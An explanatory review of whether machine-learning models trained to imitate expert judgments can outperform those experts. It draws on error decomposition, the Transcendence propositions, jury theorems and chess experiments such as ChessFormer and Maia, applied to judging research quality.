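# Can Models Trained on Expert Judgments Exceed the Experts They Imitate?

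## What it means to exceed the experts

Imitation training builds a machine-learning model from records of what skilled people said or did. The developer shows the model a case (a chess position, a scan, a grant proposal), compares its output with the expert's answer, and adjusts the model to make the expert's answer more probable. The procedure includes no check on whether the expert was right. If a reviewer gave a bad proposal a high score, training rewards the model for predicting a high score.

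*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows that some chess models play better than the players they were trained to imitate. This contradicts a plausible assumption that the paper sets out first, that a model rewarded only for matching experts should at best equal them. A year earlier, in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) asked in general terms whether imitators can exceed experts and remarked on how little discussion of the question he could find. He concluded that they can in theory, but that there was little evidence of it in practice.

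In the simplest case of Cunningham's formal model, a computer cannot exceed the expert it learns from. One person observes part of the world, forms beliefs about the rest, and writes down every observation. A computer with the same starting assumptions learns from those notes and ends up with exactly that person's beliefs, mistakes included, so it answers every new question as the person would. This limit holds for a single, perfectly consistent expert, but actual training data comes from inconsistent people, and usually from many of them.

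Research judgment, which researchers often call research taste or scientific taste, is the ability to tell which research questions, proposals, experiments or papers are more valuable than others. It is a hard case for training on expert judgments. Some definitions also cover other skills. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the ability to propose promising ideas, while *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) includes designing experiments and interpreting their results. Imitation training on reviews, ratings and publication records most directly trains the ability to judge research.

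### Three parts of an expert's error

Whether a model can exceed the experts it learns from depends on the kinds of error in their judgments. Shared error is error that most experts make in the same direction, as when a whole field underrates unfashionable work. Personal difference is a stable way in which one expert departs from the others, such as marking harshly or favoring theory. Occasion noise is variation in one expert's judgments of the same case at different times, caused by factors such as tiredness or hurry.

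The split follows the 2021 book *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, with slightly different labels. Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, where bias is the average error and noise is the variability of errors. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024), which applies the book to radiation oncology, divides noise into level noise (some judges are generally harsher than others) and pattern noise (judges react differently to particular cases), with occasion noise as the transient part of pattern noise. Personal difference therefore covers level noise and the stable part of pattern noise, and shared error is what the book calls bias.

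Wahid and colleagues point out that a psychological bias is a shared error only if it pushes everyone the same way. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, found that scientists favor ideas resembling their own work. Nearly all scientists may do this, but because their work differs, they favor different ideas, and much of the resulting error should cancel in a large and varied group. A preference for safe ideas over surprising ones, if it is a mistake, would not cancel, because it pushes people in the same direction.

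Personal differences can be stable enough for a model to learn. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had two PhD researchers rate the same 2,000 AI-generated research ideas and trained a separate model on each person's ratings. On held-out pairs of ideas, the first researcher's model matched that researcher's ordering 76.6% of the time, and the second researcher's model matched it 74.7% of the time. For the second researcher's ordering, the figures were 80.0% for their own model and 74.6% for the other. Two people are a very small sample, but the narrow gaps suggest that most of what the models learned was common to both researchers.

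An invented example makes the arithmetic concrete. A proposal is truly worth 6. Reviewers as a group undervalue it by 1. Personal difference has a variance of 1 across reviewers (variance being the average squared distance from the mean), and occasion noise has a variance of 1 as well. One reviewer's score on one day is then

score = 6 − 1 + personal difference + occasion noise,

where the last two terms each average to zero and are independent of each other. To get the mean squared error, square each score's distance from 6 and average the squares. The cross terms vanish, which leaves 1² + 1 + 1 = 3.

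If a model learns one reviewer's stable habits perfectly but not their day-to-day variation, its error is 2, averaged over the reviewers it could copy. Averaging the scores of *n* different reviewers instead reduces both the differences between reviewers and the day-to-day variation, so the error is 1 + 2/*n*.

| Source of the score | Error that remains | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, one occasion | all three parts | 3 |
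| Noise-free model of a typical reviewer | shared error and personal difference | 2 |
| Average of five reviewers | shared error and a fifth of the variation | 1.4 |
| Average of very many reviewers | shared error only | 1 |

The last 1 is beyond any averaging. A thousand more reviewers would agree ever more precisely on 5, which is the wrong answer.

### Routes past the ceiling

A model can remove noise by giving the same answer to the same case every time. It can pool many experts' judgments so that their personal differences cancel. It can rely on the right expert for each case, handling legal questions as lawyers do and questions about ciphers as cryptographers do. It can combine what different experts know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. It can also use knowledge that the labels lack, for instance from papers the raters never read.

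Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, group removing noise and pooling under "skill denoising" and call the next two "skill selection" and "skill generalization". Cunningham lists five entries: noise, specialization, interpolation between people, better priors (starting assumptions that let a computer find a pattern its human sources missed), and tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge works a bit differently. People can often recognize a good thing without being able to produce one, so a model that has learned their ratings can guide a search for the item they would rate highest. Gu and colleagues and Tong and colleagues both use trained judges this way, to steer a second model that writes research ideas. This improves the ideas produced, but the judge itself may be no better than its raters.

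Cunningham's model gives an example of combining. The answer to any question depends on three unknown weights. One person's observations determine the second weight and another person's determine the third, but neither person can work out all three. A computer with both sets of observations can, so it can correctly answer a question that neither person could.

Cunningham conjectures that if the two people in the same model also wrote down guesses about everything they hadn't observed, the computer would learn roughly the average of their beliefs and do worse than each person on what that person had observed. Relying on the right expert works only because people mostly write about what they know. Pooling can also fail because, as Abreu and colleagues note, nonexperts often hold the same misconceptions, in which case a majority vote confirms them.

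In the worked example, removing noise and pooling judgments can only reduce the error from 3 to 1. Reducing it further requires knowledge about the proposal's value that the average reviewer doesn't have. Some reviewers may have it, or it may come from another field or the results of earlier projects.

### A typical expert, a panel or the best expert

"Better than the experts" has at least three meanings. Cunningham calls a model weakly superhuman if its error is no larger than the average error of individual people, which is the comparison with a typical expert. The medium grade requires matching or beating the error of people's averaged answer, which is the comparison with a panel. The strong grade requires matching or beating the single best person. He adds a super-strong grade for a model that does at least as well on every question as the person who did best on that question.

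Beating a typical expert asks little. In the example a model gets there by dropping occasion noise, with no insight into research at all. Beating a panel depends on the size of the panel: a model that predicts the average of thousands of reviewers has an error of 1 and beats five reviewers, at 1.4, again without knowing anything that reviewers don't. (This assumes that the model adds no errors of its own, which real models do.)

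Neither the panel nor the best expert is always more accurate, as Cunningham notes. If a reviewer's personal difference on this proposal is +1, it exactly offsets the group's undervaluing. Only occasion noise remains, so the reviewer's mean squared error is 1, the same as the infinitely large panel's. A noise-free model of that one reviewer would have no error, but nobody can identify the reviewer from the scores alone.

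Zhang and colleagues use "transcendence" only for beating the best expert. They prove that when every expert is equally likely to have labeled each case, a model that reproduces the experts' mix of answers never beats the best expert, but that low-temperature sampling, which makes the model favor its most probable answers, sometimes allows it to.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took 45 pairs of ideas from natural language processing and asked which idea in each pair had performed better in experiments. A majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, about the rate of a coin toss. The best expert on each topic reached 60.0%, though that figure includes some luck because the researchers picked these experts by their scores on the same questions. The researchers' system, a language model with a paper search attached,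 reached 64.4%, beating the panel by seven pairs but the best experts by only two. The system had learned from experimental results, so its score is not evidence that a model can exceed experts by imitating them.

"Best expert" also means little unless we know how many experts were compared. Jaffe and Sherburn compare AI models with the best human attempt on each of eight research tasks. They recruited 24 people, with at least two per task. The best of two or three capable people is a respectable standard, but much lower than the best in the field.

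### Three yardsticks

A judgment also needs a yardstick to be scored against. For research, the three main ones are other experts' opinions, an institution's decision (acceptance, funding, the rank of the journal), and a later result. The choice among them can change which answer scores best. In the earlier example, a proposal is worth 6 but reviewers score it at 5 on average. Scored against fresh ratings from individual reviewers, a model that predicts 5 has a mean squared error of 2, while a model that predicts the true value has an error of 3. Scored against the true value, the first model's error is 1 and the second's is 0. Cunningham noted in 2023 that many benchmarks treat human labels as the truth, so they would fail to show a model surpassing the people who wrote the labels.

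*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures models against expert opinion. It asks which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred, using 92 pairs selected for high agreement. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the preferred answer 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. A model can also do well by this standard. Bao and colleagues used scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses to train a reward model, which scores new hypotheses as those scientists would. In biology, it predicted which of two hypotheses a scientist would call more novel 69% of the time. Conference reviewers agreed with each other on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, though the comparison is loose because the tasks differ. Even if a model beat scientists on the same task, that would show only that it predicts scientists' opinions better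 than other scientists do, and it could still be wrong about the hypotheses.

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) tested how well models predict an institution's decision. The models read a short pitch giving only a paper's question and theory, then guessed which of four prestige tiers its journal belonged to. In management research, the best fine-tuned model (one given further training on a smaller, specific set of examples) was right 59.2% of the time. A majority vote of editors and editorial board members was right 41.6% of the time, and chance is 25%. The panel was small, with about three ratings per pitch, and the model had trained on 4,479 labeled pitches. Gong and colleagues state that journal tier is a proxy for quality.

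Jaffe and Sherburn judge people and models by later results. Both propose experiments, a separate coding agent runs them, and the score is how well the finished product performs. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the best human attempt in less than half the computing time, a ratio of 2.3 with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It therefore beat the best expert in a small group by the most demanding standard, but the study doesn't isolate what imitation contributed to that result.

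Tong and colleagues use citations both to train and to test their judge. Citations are hard to classify as either results or judgments because they arrive later, as a result would, but record what other scientists paid attention to. Gong and colleagues object that venue prestige and author networks distort them.

The same items can rank differently depending on how they are judged. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some by human experts and some by a language model, and other experts reviewed the finished projects blind. Compared with the scores given before the ideas were carried out, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, and on many measures the human ideas ended up ahead. Both rounds of scores were expert opinions, but reviewers in the second round could see how the ideas had turned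 out. On those measures, a judge trained to imitate the first round would have learned to prefer the weaker set of ideas.

### Why research depends on the answer

In mathematics and programming, developers can get past the limit set by expert judgment by rewarding a model for verified proofs and for code that passes its tests, with little reliance on human opinion. Tong and colleagues point out that such rewards are difficult to apply to open-ended research judgment. A judgment about an untested idea can't be checked against a known answer, and the evidence on the idea arrives late or, as Gong and colleagues add, is noisy.

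It also takes a lot of computing and time. An attempt at one of Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks can use 40 hours on a high-end graphics processor and take five days, even though they designed the tasks for quick feedback. The experts whom Wen and colleagues recruited took nine minutes on average to give an opinion on a pair of ideas. Gu and colleagues still call such annotation time-consuming, but journals and conferences have already stored huge numbers of expert decisions that cost a developer very little to reuse. Expert opinion is therefore the easiest training signal to collect for automating research.

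Jaffe and Sherburn treat skill at choosing experiments as a multiplier on computing power, because a researcher with twice the skill reaches the same result in half the computing time. Baig and colleagues worry about AI safety research, which may need to be automated if AI development outpaces it. Human judgment is the only ground truth available for the field's hardest questions.

How much a model can gain from the easy signal depends on how scientists' errors divide among the three parts, some of which are harder to measure than others. Kahneman explained that an organization can measure noise by giving several people the same case and seeing how much their answers vary, without knowing the correct answer. Measuring shared error requires the correct answer, or at least a later result that stands in for it.

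## Mathematical conditions for outperforming the sources

The proofs about imitation assume that every possible answer has a true value, as a chess move does. The model never learns these values, and Zhang and colleagues use them only to compare the trained model with the experts. They also assume that the model has unlimited training data and can reproduce any pattern in it, so any remaining limit must come from imitation itself.

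Their framework has *k* experts. Faced with a case *x*, such as a chess position, expert *i* gives answer *y* with probability fᵢ(y|x), so an expert may answer the same case differently on different days. Every possible case has some chance of turning up in training. When one does, an expert picked at random, with equal chances, supplies the answer. The training data therefore follows the average of the experts' probabilities, known as the mixture:

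f̄(y|x) = [f₁(y|x) + f₂(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)] / k

A reward r(x, y) measures how good answer *y* is in case *x*. An expert's score, R(fᵢ), is the expert's average reward over the test cases. If the reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the score is accuracy. Transcendence means that the model scores strictly higher than the expert with the highest R(fᵢ).

### Why exact imitation falls short

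With unlimited data, the model that best predicts the experts' answers reproduces the mixture of their answer distributions. It therefore behaves like someone who picks an expert at random for each question and repeats that expert's answer.

Proposition 1 is that such a model never beats the best expert. The proof takes one line:

R(f̄) = [R(f₁) + R(f₂) + … + R(fₖ)] / k ≤ the highest R(fᵢ)

An average can't exceed the largest number in it. If three experts are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, a model whose accuracy is their average is right 60% of the time, which makes it as accurate as the typical expert but less accurate than the best one.

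The proof assumes that the model gives each answer exactly as often as the experts do, and that every expert has the same weight in every case. A model that departs from either assumption can exceed the limit.

### Low-temperature sampling as a vote

A model can depart from the experts' frequencies by favoring its most probable answers. If it normally gives answer *y* with probability p(y), the usual formula for sampling at temperature τ is

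p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all the possible answers. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. As τ approaches 0, all the probability moves to the most probable answer, or splits evenly if several tie for first place.

Language models usually get the same result by dividing their raw scores by τ and then applying the softmax function, which exponentiates each number and divides by the total. Zhang and colleagues instead apply softmax to the probabilities: exp(p(y)/τ) / Σ exp(p(y′)/τ). With this formula, a temperature of 1 doesn't return the original distribution. For example, an answer with 40% of the probability, alongside five others with 12% each, drops to about 21%. The two formulas agree in the limit as τ goes to 0, and the proofs use only that limit, so the results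 hold for both.

Always choosing a model's most probable answer amounts to taking a vote among the experts it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a novice playing chess in front of an auditorium of weak players, who all shout out moves, and playing whichever move is loudest. Each player blunders now and then, but most of them rarely make the same blunder at the same time.

By Proposition 2, the model beats the best expert at every temperature below some threshold if and only if it does so at temperature 0, where it always gives the most probable answer. The "only if" direction is immediate because the range of temperatures includes 0. The "if" direction holds because the model's score approaches its temperature 0 score as the temperature falls to 0, so if that score is strictly above the best expert's, the score at every sufficiently low temperature is too.

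Whether the vote helps depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. The table shows the chance of a right answer in three hypothetical cases, calculated with the usual formula.

| Temperature | 40% of experts right, 60% spread evenly over five wrong answers | 45% right, 55% on one wrong answer | 40% right, 42% on one wrong answer, 18% spread evenly over six others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% | 40% |
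| 0.5 | 69% | 40% | 47% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 31% | 45% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the first case, most experts are wrong, but no more than 12% choose the same wrong move. The right move is therefore the most common choice, and a model that always picks the most common choice is always right. In the second case, more experts are right than in the first, but lowering the temperature makes the model worse because the mistaken experts all choose the same wrong move. The right move's share falls to 0.45² / (0.45² + 0.55²), or about 40%, at temperature 0.5, and to zero at temperature 0.

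The third case shows why the wording of Proposition 2 matters. If every expert has these odds on every question, each is right 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the model is right 47% of the time, even though its most probable answer is always wrong. A moderate temperature helps here because it lowers the probability of the scattered errors faster than it raises the probability of the leading one. So a model can transcend at some low temperatures, but not all, even when always choosing its top answer would not.

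These percentages describe one kind of question. On a single chess position, no model can do better than the experts who found the right move. Over many positions, the vote outperforms individual experts, provided that different experts are right each time. If the same 40% were right about everything, copying any one of them would work as well as the vote.

### Noisy experts and specialists

Propositions 3 and 4 describe cases where the experts' most common answer is certain to be right. In Proposition 3, a single expert knows the right answer but, with probability ρ, picks at random from all the options instead. With four options and a ρ of 0.8, the expert is right 40% of the time, half of that by luck, and gives each wrong answer 20% of the time. The right answer is the most common one for any ρ below 1, so by Proposition 2 a model at a low enough temperature outperforms the expert it learned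 from.

Occasion noise is least harmful when the errors are random. A real reviewer who is tired or rushed may instead err in a consistent direction. If the usual mistake is to reject anything hard to follow, the errors concentrate on rejection, which could become the most probable verdict for a difficult proposal.

In Proposition 4, each expert is perfect on one group of cases and guesses at random on all the others. With five experts, five equally common groups and ten possible answers, each expert is always right on their own fifth of the cases and right by luck on a tenth of the rest, which makes them right 28% of the time overall. In every case, the mixture of their answers assigns 28% probability to the right answer and 8% to each wrong one. The most probable answer is therefore always right, even though each expert is usually wrong. The proposition requires test cases from at least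 two groups, because on a single group, that group's specialist is already perfect and cannot be outperformed.

One specialist among five sources is enough only because the other four guess at random. If those four shared a misconception, they would outvote the specialist every time.

Experts can complement each other even without separate specialties. Zhang and colleagues sketch two experts who are both usually wrong, but in opposite directions. Suppose each gives the right answer 40% of the time and makes their own characteristic error the other 60%. An equal mixture of the two puts 40% on the right answer and 30% on each error, so the right answer is the most likely. In this example, stable differences between the experts cancel out in the vote, just as random slips do.

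### How many votes it takes

A real case comes with only a few expert answers, so assuming unlimited data leaves a practical question open. The oldest result on the subject is the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents it for voters who choose between two options, are each right with the same probability above one half, and make independent errors. As the number of voters grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), the probability that the majority is right increases and approaches certainty.

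When 11 voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, put the figure at 93% for 51 voters and 98% for 101. Three voters reach just 65%, so a handful of reviews per paper yields a small part of the possible gain. Accuracy rises much more slowly when each voter is right only 51% of the time, and even a majority of 1,001 such voters is right only 74% of the time. By the same theorem, a majority is less accurate than its members when each is right less than half the time, so 11 voters with 40% accuracy produce a correct majority only 25% of the time.

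List and Goodin extended the theorem to any number of options. Voters can be right less than half the time, as long as each is more likely to choose the right option than any other single option. The first column of the table above has the same requirement. They calculated that if each voter has a 35% chance of picking the right option out of five, a 20% chance of picking one of the wrong options, and a 15% chance of picking each of the other three, the right option wins outright with a probability of 0.51 among 11 voters and 0.97 among 101.

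### Numerical scores

Reviewers often give scores, which can be combined without a vote. A model trained to minimize squared error on reviewers' scores learns to predict the average score, which pools the reviewers' judgments without a change of temperature. Proposition 1 doesn't apply because the model gives this average, which may be a score no reviewer gave, instead of repeating a randomly chosen reviewer's score.

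An identity that Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, credit to Krogh and Vedelsby measures the gain exactly. For *m* scores qᵢ with average q̄, and a true value y,

(q̄ − y)² = (1/m) Σ (qᵢ − y)² − (1/m) Σ (qᵢ − q̄)²

The crowd's error equals the average individual error minus the diversity of the scores. This follows from writing each individual error as (qᵢ − q̄) + (q̄ − y), squaring it and averaging. The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero.

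Suppose that five reviewers score a proposal worth 6 at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Their squared errors are 9, 4, 1, 0 and 1, which average 3. Their average score is 5, and the squared distances of the individual scores from it average 2. The squared error of their average score is therefore 3 − 2 = 1.

Diversity can't be negative, so the error of the average score is never larger than the reviewers' average error, whatever errors they share. The average score beats the best reviewer only if the diversity is larger than the gap between the average error and the best reviewer's error. On this proposal, one reviewer was exactly right, so the gap is 3 and the average score does worse than that reviewer. Recruiting people merely because they disagree doesn't help, because a reviewer with absurd scores increases the diversity but may increase the average error by more.

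Wood and colleagues note that people often mistakenly cite the identity as the reason all combinations of models work. It holds for squared error and a plain average. They found related identities for several other measures of error, but for right-or-wrong scoring the effect of disagreement depends on what the correct answers are. In the table, disagreement raises accuracy to 100% in the first case and lowers it to 0% in the second.

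Lowering the temperature can discard information when answers are scores. If four of ten reviewers give a proposal a 4, and two each give it a 6, a 7 and an 8, the most probable score is 4, but the average is 5.8. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested language models that judged which of two responses people preferred. The mean of a model's probability distribution over judgments was more accurate than the single most probable judgment in 92 of 120 comparisons. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that scores based on the whole distribution usually did better.

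Part of the mean's advantage comes from breaking ties. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the most probable scores were equal for 35% of pairs in one benchmark, and the mean was higher for the preferred response in 69% of those. But when Wang and colleagues rounded the mean to a whole number, it was still more accurate than the most probable score on that benchmark (75.0% against 72.2%). This supports using the mean of a model's possible scores, but it doesn't test whether imitators beat their sources, because these models weren't imitating a known panel of experts.

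### Relying on the right expert

Proposition 1 also depends on giving every expert equal weight in every case, which is unrealistic for most written material because, for example, lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. Abreu and colleagues therefore let the weights vary, writing g(i|x) for the probability that an answer to case *x* came from expert *i*. The mixture becomes Σ g(i|x) fᵢ(y|x), and a model at a temperature of 1 can now beat the best expert.

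Their Theorem 2.1 gives a condition that two experts, *a* and *b*, must satisfy for this to happen. Let rₐ(x) and r_b(x) be their expected rewards in case *x*. Averaged over the test cases,

[rₐ(x) − r_b(x)] × [g(a|x) − g(b|x)] must be greater than 0.

For the model to beat both experts, each expert must tend to supply more of the answers where that expert is better. The model beats *b* only if the average of g(a|x)[rₐ(x) − r_b(x)] is positive, and it beats *a* only if the average of g(b|x)[r_b(x) − rₐ(x)] is positive. Adding these two inequalities gives the condition.

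A lawyer might be right about 90% of legal questions and 50% of questions about ciphers, and a cryptographer the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both would score 70%. If each supplies 80% of the answers in their own field, a model trained on their answers would score 82% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5). If each supplies half the answers in both fields, it would score 70%, consistent with Proposition 1. If each supplies only 20% of the answers in their own field, it would score 58%.

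The condition is necessary but not sufficient. It holds, for example, when the expert who is better on average writes 70% of the answers on every subject, but the model is then a fixed blend of the two experts and must score below the better one. The two inequalities in the proof must hold separately, but the theorem combines them into one weaker requirement.

A model can learn to filter out experts' weaker decisions, even when the experts don't choose their subjects well. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) trained a model that estimates each person's skill in each situation while it learns what to do. It could outperform the best person it learned from, and it beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, which included robot control and chess. In peer review, editors try to match papers to specialists, but matching by topic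 helps only if the specialists are better at judging papers on that topic.

### Where the assumptions strain

The best-known assumption is that experts' errors are independent, but Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 2 doesn't require it. It requires only that the top answer score higher, on average, than the best expert does. Shared errors can make a wrong answer the top one, as in the table's second column.

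Shared mistakes are hard to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that voters who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and methods. Its preferred version of the jury theorem allows for questions on which the evidence misleads everyone, so even an enormous group remains fallible.

Suppose that the shared evidence points the right way on 80% of proposals, and each reviewer is right 70% of the time on those. On the other 20%, the evidence is misleading and each reviewer is right 30% of the time. Each reviewer is then right on 62% of proposals overall. If their errors were independent, a majority vote among very many such reviewers would almost always be right, but here its accuracy levels off at 80%. That is still 18 percentage points higher than any of these reviewers achieves alone. An unusual reviewer who recognized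 misleading evidence often enough to be right on 85% of proposals would outperform the vote.

A vote also fails when nobody offers the right answer. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) had three AI models answer 150 competition mathematics questions and took a majority vote over each model's 16 attempts at each question. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 attempts only 43% of the time, so a better way of choosing among them could not have corrected most of the errors. A human panel may include the right answer more often, because the judgments of separate people share far fewer causes than attempts by a single model.

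The proofs also assume full coverage, meaning that the experts' answers to each case are known. This assumption is less well known and probably more troublesome for research. It makes sense if the same cases recur often, but chess positions rarely recur after about move 15. Zhang and colleagues respond that their chess model represents similar positions in similar ways, which could let it pool moves across them. They offer a map of the model's internal representations as support, but no theorem covers this pooling.

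Every research proposal is new, and at most a few reviewers will have judged it. A model must therefore rely on votes on earlier proposals that look similar, and deciding whether they are similar in the ways that matter is itself a research judgment. Unusual proposals have the fewest useful precedents, so the proofs offer the least assurance about them, although good judgment would be especially valuable there.

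Finally, the reward has to be fixed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, jury theorems assume that some fact makes an answer correct, independently of who votes and how. Such a fact exists for a mathematical conjecture, but may not exist for "Should we fund this?" until someone specifies whether the aim is a likely success or a small chance of a large one. Reviewers with different aims can disagree without any of them being mistaken. The outcome may also depend on the vote, since a rejected project may never produce the result that would have shown its worth. Even with a clear aim, the evidence available at the time may not settle how a project will turn out, which limits both reviewers and models.

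Using expert opinion in place of the true value provides a fixed reward, but that reward always favors the experts' most common answer. If each expert in the table's second case independently gives the right answer 45% of the time and the same wrong answer 55% of the time, two experts agree with each other 50.5% of the time (0.45² + 0.55²). A model that always gives that wrong answer is never right, but it agrees with an expert 55% of the time and so scores higher than every expert.

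## Experiments with chess players, simulated experts and noisy labels

Chess provides the fixed reward that the proofs require, because games have winners and a strong program can grade any single move. Zhang and colleagues tested their propositions on ChessFormer, a set of 50-million-parameter models trained on human games from Lichess, a free chess site. Many of the "experts" were weak players. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reported that the average Lichess rating was 1525 and that only 5% of players were rated below 1000.

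### ChessFormer

Three models trained only on games by players rated below 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. Each learned to predict the next character in written records of the games. The records contained the moves and the result but no ratings, and the models received neither the board nor the rules.

Zhang and colleagues rated each model by having it play Stockfish, a leading chess program, at three strength levels, with 100 games at each. They had already placed those levels at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 on the Lichess scale, using several hundred games against bots with Lichess ratings. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, so its rating also reflects how well it had learned the rules. The models' ratings are less certain than a person's because they depend on the calibration of Stockfish's levels and on games against a program that makes different mistakes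 than people do.

The first two models exceeded their sources, but only at low temperatures. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most probable move, they reached ratings of about 1500 (elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the first). By the standard rating formula, a player with a 500-point advantage scores about 95% of the points, so the first model should easily beat any player it learned from. The third model did not exceed its sources.

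To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the first model played at a temperature of 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish level. At each of the model's moves, they sampled 100 alternative moves at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Stockfish's best move | One of Stockfish's top five |
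|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.80% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The gain averaged 2.15 percentage points per move, but it was concentrated in a small share of positions, some with gains of more than 5 points. This fits how weak players often play reasonably until they lose the game with one serious blunder.

A gain from a lower temperature doesn't by itself show that a model has pooled human expertise. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) compared closely related chess models and found that their ratings differed by about 30 points when they always played their top move, but by about 670 when they sampled. Sampling lowers the rating of any model that gives bad moves some probability, whether it learned those moves from people or never learned to rule them out. The stronger evidence in ChessFormer is that two models exceeded the rating caps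 on their training data.

Zhang and colleagues state that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability. Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* agrees, and treats the model as a way to extract what a group of players already knows. Many of the players the model learned from would also play most of the moves it favors, but unlike them, it plays those moves consistently for a whole game.

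### Pooling players or removing blunders

ChessFormer may succeed because choosing the most popular move cancels stable differences between players, or because it removes lapses that the same player would avoid on another day. The experiment can't distinguish these causes. In one hypothetical group, every player finds the right move 40% of the time and otherwise errs at random. In another, 40% of the players always find the right move, and each of the others has a favorite mistake. Both groups produce the same mix of moves. The records omit players' names, so models trained on the two groups would be nearly the same, apart from the influence of any clues to a player's identity in a game's earlier moves.

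Training a model on a single player's moves would distinguish the two groups. The model would recover the right move in the first group but repeat that player's most common mistake in the second. Zhang and colleagues did not train such a model.

Their explanation for the third model's failure has the same ambiguity. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a noisy player rated 2000. To support this, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that came up more than 100 times in a million games. Moves varied most in the games below 1000 and least in the games below 1500. But this measure combines disagreement between players with each player's own inconsistency. It also leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely recur, and includes openings, where players often choose between equally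 good moves. The result is consistent with their explanation, but three datasets are too few to establish it.

One of the smaller experiments isolates the effect of pooling. It used five simulated experts, each of whom applied a slightly wrong version of the correct rule for sorting items into ten classes. Each expert's rule stayed fixed, so none had any occasion noise. A model trained on 10,000 of their labels beat the best expert when the experts differed enough and the temperature was low. Pooling alone can therefore be enough to outperform the best expert, at least when the experts' errors are independent by design.

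Real players have stable errors too. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) adapted a general model to each of 400 Lichess players. Given 100 games by an unnamed player, they identified the player by checking whose model predicted the moves best. This worked 98.3% of the time with all moves and 98.9% with blunders alone.

A slight tendency is enough to identify a player over thousands of moves, so most blunders need not be personal habits. The personal models were only 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the best general model, so most of what is predictable about a player seems to be common to players of similar strength.

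*CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) came closer to the missing test by adapting a general chess model separately to each of 14 top players. Each adapted model played its most probable move, as ChessFormer does at low temperature. On a scale set by Stockfish, the adapted models all rated within 40 points of the general model's 1890. The model adapted to grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura moved furthest toward its player and lost the most strength. Because these models play well below the people they imitate, they can't show what removing a grandmaster's occasional lapses would achieve.

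### Why imitation falls behind strong players

The Maia models allow the same comparison at more skill levels. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine models, one for each rating band from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, on 12 million Lichess games each. In a given position, Maia plays the move it predicts a human at that level is most likely to play, without calculating what might follow.

Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, report that each model plays above the level of its training games. They compare the model trained on 1100-level play to a committee of players whose individual mistakes average out. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives that model's bot a Lichess rating of 1487, about 300 to 400 points above the level of its training games.

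A popular move among weak players is often popular among stronger ones too. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that models trained on players rated 1100 and 1900 chose the same move in 65% of positions. The players differ less in which move they favor than in how reliably they find it.

Still, some of weak players' mistakes are predictable. CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group behind Maia, reports that when a player makes a terrible blunder, the model predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time, which would be impossible if blunders were random. Anderson and colleagues show a position in which, according to the models, players choose a tempting but wrong pawn move until they reach a rating of about 1500. Players below that level share this error, so a model that imitates them and always plays their most popular move will repeat it every time.

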